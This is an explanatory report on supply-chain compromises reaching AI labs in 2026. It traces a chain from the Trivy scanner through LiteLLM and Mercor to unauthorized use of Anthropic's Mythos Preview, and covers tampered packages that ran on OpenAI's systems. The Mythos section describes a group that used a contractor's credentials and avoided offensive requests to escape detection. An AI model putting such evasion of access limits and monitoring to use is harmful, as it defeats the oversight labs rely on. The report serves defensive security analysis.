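# Cascading compromises through the AI development supply chain

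## What outside suppliers hold, and how a breach passes from one to the next

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder breaks into an outside firm or software project that the target relies on, then uses what that supplier holds or distributes to reach the target. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2021), studied 24 such attacks dating from January 2020 to early July 2021. The products involved ranged from network-management software to passenger systems for airlines.

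Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors. They rely on outside suppliers to find expert workers, test models, run computers, check logins and write much of the code on their machines. These suppliers include volunteers who publish free software and have no contract with the lab. Each supplier holds something that belongs to the lab or has some way into its systems. A lab therefore needs to know which audits, and which divisions inside its own systems, keep a supplier's breach from spreading to it.

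### What labs get from outside

Much of a model's behaviour comes from people whom labs pay to write example answers and grade the model's answers. Specialist firms recruit these workers. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, medical doctors and PhD holders doing the grading, and put one such firm's annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion. Mercor is a competitor valued at $10 billion, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

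A recruiting or labelling firm typically holds its contractors' personal records. It also holds the lab's questions, grading instructions and finished data, from which a competitor could work out what the lab wants its next model to do. Sometimes it holds data about the lab's users as well. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots through the labelling platforms Alignerr and Outlier said they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). They also said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar ones. How much data a breach of a labelling firm could expose therefore depends partly on what the lab removes before sending the work.

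Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 had access to early versions of the model and a selection of internal results. Some tested it with its safety mitigations removed, and some could read its reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. Government bodies get similar access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and OpenAI reported that this helped the centre's team understand the system's architecture.

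An evaluator with this kind of access may hold only a credential, such as a password, key or token, along with transcripts and confidential notes, and have no copy of the model. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential and require the tester to take all reasonably necessary steps to protect them, but they don't specify any technical safeguards. Many evaluators also run tests in their own environments, with the model's safeguards deliberately lowered. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review of what it expects in those environments, including isolation from other systems, credential handling and incident notification.

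*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Cloud hosts run the machines on which labs train models and on which finished models answer requests, a stage called inference. A machine has to load the model weights, the numbers learned in training, before it can answer anything, so hosting firms routinely have the weights on their hardware. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model.

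Hosts can still limit who has access to what. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, sells access to models from several makers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each maker delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the maker's inference and training software into an account owned by the Bedrock team. The team has one such account per maker in each region. Makers cannot access these accounts, so they cannot see the service's logs or customers' prompts. This is an example of segmentation, which means dividing systems, accounts and data so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Each maker still depends on Amazon to protect the copied software.

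Labs also use the same business services as other internet companies. OpenAI's published list of outside firms that process its business customers' data had 19 entries in July 2026. Six provide cloud infrastructure, and others handle customer support, content moderation, data warehousing and user authentication. These firms typically hold names, email addresses, support messages and usage records. A login service is more sensitive, because the lab's systems admit anyone it authenticates. OpenAI limits what it shares. Support firms process only what a customer chooses to share in a support case, and moderation platforms keep samples of flagged content only during the review. The list is far from complete, because it omits suppliers that never handle this category of data.

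Unlike most suppliers, the volunteers who write open-source code generally hold nothing belonging to the lab, but their code runs on the lab's machines and can reach whatever those machines can reach. Programmers install this code in reusable pieces called packages, which they get from public stores called registries. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm for JavaScript. A package that other software needs is called a dependency, and dependencies have dependencies of their own. Much of the installing happens in a build pipeline (also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automated system that tests, builds, signs and releases software. Pipelines often hold the credentials needed to publish the finished software.

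*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes an early case from AI development. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. Developers who installed PyTorch's nightly test version could receive the malicious package, which collected usernames, files and environment variables, where programs often keep credentials. Model files can also carry malicious code. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

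### Cascades and common exposure

In a cascade, a breach at one organisation provides the code, credentials or information used against the next. Suppliers are upstream of the organisations they supply, which are downstream. An intruder who gets in downstream may at first have only a foothold, a point of unauthorised access from which they can go further.

The compromise of 3CX, which makes a desktop application for business customers, was the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise leading to another. According to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, a 3CX employee installed a tampered copy of a discontinued trading program from another company, Trading Technologies. This gave the intruders access to 3CX's environment, and they then compromised the systems on which 3CX built its application for Windows and macOS. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, but only some received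 harmful software. Investigators at the security firm Mandiant called this a "cascading software supply chain compromise" (SANS, *3CX Supply Chain Attack Enabled by Trading Technologies Supply Chain Attack*, 2023). Mandiant meant a chain of two supply-chain attacks, but the term can also be used more widely for a breach that passes from a single supplier to its customer.

Code was the carrier at both links in the 3CX case. The downstream organisation installs it willingly, because it trusts the source.

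Stolen credentials can spread a breach without anyone downstream installing anything. An intruder who breaks into a labelling firm might find a working password for a lab's file store and log in. The login would appear in the lab's systems as the labelling firm's own.

Stolen information is the least direct of the three ways a breach can spread. An intruder who has read a support firm's correspondence with a lab can write to one of the lab's employees, quote a real support case and ask for a login. The stolen messages don't give the intruder access by themselves, but they make the request believable.

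Of the 24 attacks that ENISA examined, 66% targeted the supplier's code and 20% its data. Passwords and keys, which the agency classifies as "configurations", are not among the leading categories. This may be partly because a tampered software update leaves copies on many customers' machines for researchers to examine, while the use of a stolen password leaves traces mainly in the victim's own logs.

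In a common exposure, unlike a cascade, one supplier's breach affects several customers at once without any further intrusion. If an intruder copies the database of a firm that stores support messages for forty companies, all forty lose data even though nobody has entered their systems. Segmentation inside a customer's network can contain an intruder who arrives through a supplier, but it doesn't protect data already on the supplier's machines. The customer can limit that exposure only by sending less data or having the supplier delete it sooner. A common exposure can also lead to a cascade if the copied messages include a password that still works. Rotating the password, which means cancelling it and issuing a new one, prevents this if the customer hears of the breach in time.

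Two related kinds of incident fall outside both definitions. In one, attackers exploit a flaw in a product that many organisations run, without breaching its maker. The criminal group Cl0p did this in 2023 with MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and Nolan puts the toll at hundreds of organisations and nearly 100 million individuals. In the other, an attacker uploads a new malicious package and waits for people to install it by mistake. ENISA excluded three such cases from its count because nobody had compromised an existing package or the registry itself. The PyTorch incident of 2022 is also doubtful on that test, because the harm spread through code but Smith and Ingram mention no breached organisation upstream. It still belongs in any account of AI suppliers, since a lab that installs the package suffers the same damage whether or not a supplier was breached.

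### The vocabulary of defence

Several defences apply when new code enters a system. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, so new releases don't install automatically. A cooldown refuses any package version younger than a set age, which gives others time to notice a malicious release; npm-style tools call this setting minimumReleaseAge. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a piece of software was built. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists all the components in a piece of software, so its owner can quickly check for a bad package.

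Customers can rarely inspect a supplier's systems, so they usually rely on documents. The most common in American business software is the SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on whether a firm's stated security controls exist and operate. ENISA recommends that customers also classify the information they share with each supplier, write audit rights and incident notification into contracts, and carry out routine security audits.

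### A scale of outcomes

"Breach" can mean a leaked mailing list or a stolen model. Five levels separate the outcomes that matter most to a lab.

| Level | What the intruder obtains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Personal data | Names, contact details, identity records or conversations of users, staff or contractors | Harm to the people concerned; little insight into the lab's models |
| 2. Training data and project details | Data sets, grading instructions, plans | Competitors can learn what the lab is working on and how |
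| 3. Source code and signing keys | The lab's own programs, and the keys with which it marks software as genuine | The intruder can study the code; with a key, altered software can pass as the lab's |
| 4. Use of an unreleased model | The ability to send it requests, possibly with fewer safeguards | The lab can end the access once it notices |
| 5. Model weights | A copy of the model itself | The lab cannot take the copy back |

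The order reflects how much of a lab's technical capability an intruder gains. It does not reflect harm to individuals, since a leak of contractors' identity documents can hurt far more people than a leak of source code. Intruders also need not move through the categories in order, because someone with the right credential can use an unreleased model without ever seeing the lab's code. Some boundaries are rough. OpenAI (2025) says its security measures protect training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets", and an algorithmic secret might be in a project document or in source code.

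Most recorded supply-chain attacks aimed at the lower levels. ENISA found that 58% of the attacks it studied sought customers' data, mainly personal data and intellectual property. Its sample predates today's AI industry and includes no frontier labs, so it is weak evidence of what intruders want from one.

### Who vouches for a fact

Almost everything public about these breaches comes from the organisations that suffered them, and they have reasons to say little, since customers may leave and lawyers read every statement. A press account of how a breach spread can therefore look complete even though one of its steps is a guess. In 66% of the attacks that ENISA analysed, the supplier did not know how the intruders had got in, or did not disclose it. Fewer than 9% of the customers downstream did not know how the attack had reached them. ENISA could not establish how attackers entered the servers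 of SITA, which runs passenger systems for airlines, or whether they went on to enter Air India's systems.

A detail of a breach is labelled confirmed if the affected organisation or an authority, such as a regulator, has stated it, reported if a news outlet has it from sources, and claimed if only the intruders assert it. Press coverage of a single incident often mixes all three. Nolan's coverage of the 2026 breach at Mercor included the company's confirmation that an attack on an open-source package had affected it, unconfirmed reports that customers' data sets might have been taken, and a claim by the extortion group Lapsus$ that it held as much as four terabytes of data.

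Extortionists gain by exaggerating, so their claims alone are weak evidence, though published samples of the data can make them more credible. A company that confirms a breach may not have disclosed its full extent, and a statement that it found "no evidence of access" is only as reliable as the logs behind it. Security researchers who take apart a malicious package can establish what the code was able to do, but seldom what it did inside a particular victim's network.

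## Case report: from a security scanner to an unreleased Anthropic model

Mercor's breach was part of a chain of compromises that began in late February 2026, when intruders stole a credential from a free security tool. The chain passed through Aqua Security, LiteLLM and Mercor. Each has published its own account, so the early links are unusually well documented. The last link depends on Bloomberg's reporting alone. Bloomberg reported that on 7 April, members of a private online forum began using an AI model that Anthropic had kept from general release.

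### Trivy: a rotation that left gaps

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for security flaws, and programmers often run it automatically in their build pipelines. Aqua Security, a security company, maintains it and sells a product that includes it. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), intruders exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automation on GitHub, a site where programmers store and build code, and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials, but it missed some, and the intruders used those to keep their access.

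On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, they used it to start replacing the project's published code. They released a malicious version, 0.69.4, and repointed existing version labels, 76 of 77 on one Trivy component and all seven on another. As a result, even pipelines that used the same fixed version label as the day before received altered code. That code collected the credentials it could reach and then let the normal scan run, so users saw the output they expected. Aqua now advises users to pin to the exact fingerprint of the code, which nobody can repoint.

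The Trivy team identified the attack and removed the malicious files at about 20:38 UTC the same evening, but according to Aqua, one altered component remained a risk until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the intruders, who had regained access, put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of ready-to-run software, and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned customers who had downloaded the affected versions between 19 March and 01:36 UTC on 23 March that the attackers might have taken their pipeline secrets, cloud credentials and other keys.

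Aqua's commercial product seems to have escaped the compromise. Aqua builds it outside GitHub, and it shares no code repositories, pipelines, secrets or signing systems with the open-source project. It also lags behind the open-source version, and Aqua reviews new code for security before adding it. Aqua has an obvious interest in reporting that its paying customers are safe. Still, the delay alone would probably have protected the product, since by Aqua's count users could download version 0.69.4 for only about three hours and twenty minutes. The case therefore doesn't show whether the segmentation would have protected it without the delay.

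### LiteLLM: forty minutes on PyPI

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programmers connect to AI models from many companies through one interface. Its developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline as a security check.

On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, and a second soon after. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the project's official release process and uploaded the files directly. The two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, contained code designed to collect passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from any machine that installed either one, and send them to a domain that LiteLLM does not own.

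LiteLLM gives two different lengths of time for the exposure. It says the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which would put the end at about 11:20 UTC, but it also tells users that they may be affected if they installed or upgraded the package without pinning its version up to 16:00 UTC. The later time matches *Security Townhall Updates*, in which LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write after a public meeting that the team had worked with PyPI to delete the packages by 16:00. The longer window probably runs to deletion rather than quarantine. It is the safer one for a company deciding whether to rotate its credentials, while the shorter one is a better guide to how many people could have downloaded the files.

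Even 40 minutes was long enough to reach many machines. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month. At that average rate, it would be downloaded about 90,000 times in 40 minutes, although many of those downloads would be of older versions or automatic repeats by the same organisations.

The same article dates the malicious packages to 27 March and also attributes that date to the first lawsuit against Mercor. LiteLLM's date is correct. On the evening of 24 March UTC, Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, was already describing both versions on a public security mailing list, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. Coopersmith also wrote that the attackers appeared to have used the Trivy compromise to reach other packages.

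LiteLLM reached the same view, in careful words. Its notice speaks of a "suspected" supply-chain attack and says that the company believes the compromise originated from Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff are more specific about how this could happen, and name three contributing factors:

- Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, so a compromised component could reach credentials meant for other steps.
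- The credentials for publishing releases sat in that environment as long-lived secrets.
- The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version.

The scanner did not need any of the publishing credentials to do its job. Dholakia and Jaff currently believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials during the scan and sent them to the attackers. They do not say which day this happened, but Aqua's and Docker's dates put it between 19 March and the attack on LiteLLM five days later.

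LiteLLM says that customers who ran its official Docker image were unaffected, because that image pins its dependencies and does not use the PyPI packages. It says the same of users of its cloud service and people who installed the software directly from its source code.

The repairs closely matched the three factors. LiteLLM replaced its keys, stopped releasing new versions and hired Mandiant to examine the build and publishing systems. It planned to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments, replace long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages. On 30 March it announced a clean version from a rebuilt pipeline.

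### Mercor: six days of access

By 2 April, Mercor had confirmed its breach and told Nolan that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. It gave a fuller account on 25 June, when it finished an investigation that involved Mandiant, the security firm Latacora and law enforcement.

Mercor told affected workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the malicious code enabled an intruder to access some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. It also said that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity". Six days is a long time for an intruder to have access, especially since public warnings began on the first day. That day, Coopersmith told anyone who had installed version 1.82.8 that their credentials had gone to the attacker. LiteLLM advised rotating every credential on an affected machine immediately. Mercor has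 not said which credentials it rotated or when, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether faster rotation would have kept the intruder out.

The letter also mistakenly describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", which is what Trivy is. This error does not undermine the dates, but it shows that even a confirmed account can be wrong about links further upstream, where the company writing it has no direct knowledge.

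How much data the intruder took is in dispute. Lapsus$ claimed four terabytes, including source code and database records, but The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the group claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web divides the larger figure into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, citing court filings and the hackers' own claims. The court filings are weak support, because complaints can repeat press reports of an extortionist's figure, and the press can then cite the complaints, without anyone having measured the data. *Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, attributes its own "several terabytes" to public reporting and to allegations in litigation.

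Nolan reports that Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include messages from Mercor's internal chat system, support tickets and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and contractors. The samples are some evidence that the group has real data from Mercor, but they don't show how much.

Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that no employee data was involved. Mercor's public update gives no number, but the first class action alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people. The two statements are compatible, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million.

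Mercor also says that the effect on its customers' information was very limited, because many of them run their projects on their own platforms rather than Mercor's. An AI lab can arrange this kind of segmentation for itself. However, Mercor's statement is the only public evidence of how well it worked, and Mercor had a commercial reason to reassure the labs that pay it. Mercor does not say that all its customers work this way, and it shared its detailed findings only privately with each customer.

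Mercor says that since the breach it has audited its outside software, started rotating all credentials regularly, tightened its cloud and network controls, and brought in round-the-clock monitoring.

### The labs and the courts

The Next Web, citing Wired, reported on 4 April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. Meta had made no public statement by then. OpenAI said it was investigating and had not paused its current projects. The Next Web's summary lists Anthropic as investigating too, but the article says only that Anthropic had not commented on its exposure.

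The labs were concerned about their training methods as well as personal data. The Next Web describes these methods as harder for competitors to copy than a data set. A leak of them would put the breach at the second of the five levels, training data and project details. Neither Mercor nor any lab has publicly confirmed that such material left Mercor's systems.

Meta's pause seems to have become permanent. According to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, Meta said that it had ended its work with Mercor after a security review. This seems to conflict with Mercor's 25 June update, which says that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the last few months. Perhaps Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab, or counts only the labs that remained its customers. According to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation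 and buys Deeptune*, Mercor told investors in July, despite losing Meta, that it could raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October, and that it already had at least one offer at that price. The talks were at an early stage. Dina lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

Contractors filed at least four class actions in the federal court for the Northern District of California in April, according to HR Dive. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, a later article on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports at least seven. The plaintiffs say that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some of the claims also concern Mercor's ordinary practices, such as sharing background checks with its partners. Mercor denies the allegations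 and calls them speculative.

The lawsuits could help answer the wider question, because a court can order a company to hand over documents it would never publish, possibly including its logs, its investigators' findings and a list of the credentials the malicious code took. For now, the complaints add allegations to what Mercor has said, and some rest on the same press reports as other accounts.

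### Mythos Preview: a contractor's access and details from the breach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days after the intruder's access to Mercor ended, but did not release it generally. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and had written working attacks that used them. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes this arrangement, which Anthropic calls Project Glasswing, as an attempt to give defenders a head start.

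Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg reported, citing documentation and a person familiar with the matter, that a small group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Kachwala (2026), relaying the report for Reuters in *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, wrote that the group met in a private online forum and used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity purposes.

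SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group located the model using that person's credentials and details from the Mercor breach. Bloomberg's source also said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access.

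Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through the environment of one of its outside suppliers. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. Anthropic thus confirmed an investigation but not the access itself. It made the statement within about a day of Bloomberg's article, before any thorough investigation could have finished.

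The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that its members could use the model but much weaker evidence of how they gained access. The claim that the Mercor breach played a role rests on what Bloomberg's source said and on documents that Bloomberg saw. SiliconANGLE and Quiroz-Gutierrez repeat the claim from Bloomberg, so their articles are not independent support, and The Next Web's article on the incident doesn't mention Mercor.

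If the account is right, the group reached the fourth of the five levels, use of an unreleased model, which the lab can end once it notices. Anthropic seems to have had trouble noticing, since the access had lasted two weeks when the story appeared. SiliconANGLE reports that members avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. That would make sense if Anthropic watched mainly for dangerous requests, since ordinary requests from a valid account would not stand out. Nothing in the public reports suggests that the group obtained the model weights.

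### TeamPCP and the arrests of August 2026

Most investigators attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to TeamPCP, a group that became prominent in late 2025. The malicious code in Trivy carried the group's name. Aqua notes that someone else could have planted the name, but thinks the attribution is plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, quotes Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group, who calls TeamPCP "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a structured criminal crew. The group compromises a tool that programmers use, takes credentials from those who install it, uses the credentials to compromise the tools they make, and then repeats the process. The step from Trivy to LiteLLM fits this pattern. Some reports also attribute Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that hit more than 180 npm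 packages in September 2025, to TeamPCP. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, finds no sign that the group was behind the original program and says that it copied the program later.

On 26 August the Australian Federal Police, with the FBI and the Western Australian police, arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) lists eight charges against the younger man and six against the older. The most serious carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Vicens's *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* gives the same total of 14. No court had tried these accusations when the two men first appeared.

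At the press conference, an FBI representative connected the arrests to a large supply-chain attack that TeamPCP launched in March 2026 and called one of the men the group's alleged leader. The Australian police commander would say only that both were alleged members. The FBI declined to name the affected software, according to ramimac.me's unofficial transcript, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), but the timing and the description fit Trivy and LiteLLM. The man whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as the leader had told the site in July that he stopped working with TeamPCP in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM, and that at least one other person had taken over, though he has an obvious reason to say so.

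The Australian police estimate that the whole campaign, which reached more than 1,000 organisations, took at least 300 gigabytes of data. Lapsus$ claims to have taken more than ten times as much from Mercor alone. The police estimate does not refute this claim, because it is a minimum and may leave out data that other groups took later with credentials that TeamPCP sold or shared. But the claim is far higher than any figure an authority has endorsed. Better figures may follow, as the police also seized about 100 terabytes of data from a single address and were still examining it. They said that these were the first arrests in the investigation and that more were possible.

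### What supports each link

| Link | Date (2026) | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders steal a Trivy token; the rotation misses some credentials | Late February to 1 March | Aqua Security | Confirmed |
| Malicious versions of Trivy appear | 19 to 23 March | Aqua Security; Docker | Confirmed |
| Compromised Trivy exposes LiteLLM's publishing credentials | Between 19 and 24 March | Dholakia and Jaff | Confirmed, but only as LiteLLM's present understanding |
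| Two malicious LiteLLM versions appear on PyPI | 24 March | LiteLLM | Confirmed |
| An intruder enters Mercor's systems through the LiteLLM attack and downloads data | 24 to 30 March | Mercor | Confirmed |
| The intruder takes four terabytes | By 2 April | Lapsus$, in Nolan | Claimed |
| A private group uses Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Bloomberg, in Kachwala | Reported; Anthropic confirms an investigation |
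| The group combines a contractor's credentials with details from the Mercor breach | 7 April | Bloomberg, in SiliconANGLE | Reported |

### Would each link have failed without the one before?

A useful test of whether each event caused the next is to ask whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The events follow each other so neatly that people may assume a causal link without checking.

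The incomplete rotation at Trivy passes this test most clearly. Aqua admits that the intruders kept their access through credentials its team had failed to cancel. Companies rarely gain from such admissions, so this one is more credible than a reassurance from Aqua would be. If the team had cancelled every credential on 1 March, the intruders would have had to break in again to publish anything on 19 March. They might have managed it, since they did regain access after the first clean-up, but they would have faced a team that was already on its guard.

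There is good evidence that the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing credentials through the Trivy compromise. LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner unpinned, the scanner could access the credentials, and the malicious packages followed within five days. However, in its first notice LiteLLM also raised the possibility that someone had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account, and it published both of its reports on the incident while Mandiant was still working to confirm the source. The two explanations may describe the same theft, because a stolen publishing credential lets an attacker act as the maintainer.

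Of the changes that would have addressed LiteLLM's three factors, separating the scan from the release is the most likely to have stopped the chain. If the scan had run in its own environment, the compromised scanner would have found no publishing credentials there, even if no one knew that Trivy was compromised. Pinning would have worked only if LiteLLM had pinned to a version that the attackers had not altered. Short-lived credentials would have narrowed the opportunity without closing it, because an intruder inside the pipeline during a release might still have caught one in use.

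Mercor says that the malicious LiteLLM code gave the intruder access, and that access began on the day the packages appeared, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is unclear how the data reached Lapsus$, a different group better known for tricking employees into giving up their logins. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think TeamPCP had recently begun to work with Lapsus$, which would explain it, but Nolan could not establish how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor also has some reason to prefer an explanation in which the fault began with a tool that thousands of others used. This is less of a worry because outside investigators were involved, although Mercor has published only its own summary of what they found. On the evidence so far, Mercor would probably have escaped this breach if the LiteLLM packages had been clean.

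The final link is much weaker. Nothing malicious passed from Mercor to Anthropic or its evaluation contractor. If Bloomberg is right, the group got information from Mercor and working credentials from a person who already had them. On that account, the information from Mercor would not have let the group log in without the contractor's access.

It is less clear what would have happened without the Mercor breach. The person with the credentials would still have belonged to the forum, which The Next Web describes as gathering intelligence on unreleased models, so its members had other information to work from. They might have found the model anyway, perhaps later. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the companies in the programme and that a leak "was bound to happen". His estimate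 is a guess, but it fits the numbers that Anthropic announced. The Mercor breach therefore seems to have helped the group, but it has not been shown to be necessary, so it would go too far to say that a flaw in Trivy's automation gave strangers access to Mythos Preview.

The useful defences at the first three joins are complete credential rotation, isolated pipeline steps and fast replacement of exposed keys. None of these would have stopped someone from using a contractor's valid login. The boundary between the supplier's environment and Anthropic's own systems, which Anthropic says held, would not have stopped this either, because the model could be used from the supplier's side.

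Neither Anthropic's statement nor Bloomberg's account, as other outlets relay it, makes clear whether the contractor's work included Mythos Preview, and the safeguards that might have helped depend on the answer. If it did not, the credentials gave more access than the job required, and limiting them to the models under evaluation would have stopped the group. If it did, the credentials gave appropriate access but the wrong people were using them. Anthropic or the contractor would have had to distinguish one person's normal use from a group's, for example by tying the login to a particular device or looking for use from several places at once.

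## Case reports: compromised packages on OpenAI's own systems

The LiteLLM attack reached the labs, if at all, through a contractor, but tampered packages ran on OpenAI's own machines twice in the spring of 2026. The first ran on 31 March in the pipeline that signs OpenAI's Mac applications, and the second in May on two employees' devices. The company published an account of each incident and named the missing control that had let the package in.

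### What a signing certificate does

A signing certificate lets a computer check who made a program. The developer signs each release with a secret key, and the certificate, which on a Mac comes from Apple, ties that key to the developer's name. When someone opens the program, the operating system uses the signature to check whether the code has changed since the developer signed it.

Apple adds a second check, called notarization. The developer sends the signed program to Apple, which scans it for malicious code and records its approval. By default, a Mac blocks newly downloaded software without this approval, though the user can override the block.

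OpenAI uses "certificate" loosely to include the secret key. An intruder with both could sign a malicious program so that it looked like a genuine copy of ChatGPT. Signing keys are therefore on the third of the five levels, alongside source code. Theft is also hard to detect, because copying a key leaves the original in place and the copy may not show up until someone uses it.

### Axios: a tampered package in the signing job

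Axios is a package that programs use to send requests over the web. Developers download it up to 100 million times a week, according to Cisco Talos, a security research group. On 31 March attackers took over a maintainer's npm account and published two tampered versions, The Hacker News reports. Google's threat intelligence group attributes the attack to a North Korean group it calls UNC1069, so TeamPCP was probably not responsible. The tampered versions were available for about three hours.

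OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated GitHub job used in signing its Mac applications downloaded and ran one of the two compromised Axios versions. The job had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for four products: the ChatGPT desktop application, the coding tool Codex, Codex's command-line version and the Atlas browser.

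OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not stolen the certificate. It cited when the code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and unspecified "other mitigating factors". This suggests that the certificate was not in the job when the malicious code was looking for credentials. At LiteLLM, by contrast, the publishing credentials were always present in an environment that every step of the pipeline shared. OpenAI has not published the job's timings or said whether the order of the steps was a deliberate protection or an accident.

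OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway because some chance of theft remained, and Mac users could have installed malicious software in OpenAI's name. The replacement made it much less important whether the theft had happened, but it required OpenAI to rebuild every affected application and every Mac user to update.

OpenAI also hired an outside forensic firm, checked its published software for unauthorised changes and reviewed everything that Apple had notarized under the old certificate. It found nothing unexpected. The notarization review is fairly good evidence that nobody had a fake OpenAI program notarized, because Apple's approvals are recorded outside the compromised job. But it would not reveal a program that someone had signed with a stolen key and never sent to Apple.

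OpenAI announced the incident on 10 April and scheduled full revocation of the old certificate for 8 May, because revoking it immediately could have stopped people from installing or first opening genuine copies of its older applications. In the meantime, it arranged with Apple to block new notarizations under that certificate, so a Mac would block a newly signed fake unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI told users not to install its applications from links in emails, messages or advertisements, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

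### A floating tag and no cooldown

OpenAI says the root cause was a misconfigured job. A component of the job used a floating tag instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact copy of the code. A floating tag is a version label that can be moved to different code, and the Trivy attackers had moved tags of this kind twelve days earlier. The job also had no minimumReleaseAge, the setting that creates a cooldown.

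A cooldown of even one day would have kept the tampered version out, since it was never more than about three hours old. It is less clear whether pinning the component to a commit hash would have done so. A hash freezes the component's own code, but that code may still fetch the newest version of Axios each time it runs, unless it also lists exact versions of the packages it needs. OpenAI does not explain how the floating tag led to the new version of Axios. Of the two faults, the missing cooldown is the better-supported explanation.

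OpenAI said on 10 April that it had corrected the job. Fixing the same fault on its employees' computers took longer.

### TanStack: two devices and four sets of keys

TanStack is a family of free packages for building web applications. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that on 11 May, TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in the project's publishing process and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud after the self-spreading program of 2025, hit more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI the same day. According to heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, an outside researcher spotted the malicious TanStack versions after 20 minutes, but nobody yet knew how many people had installed them.

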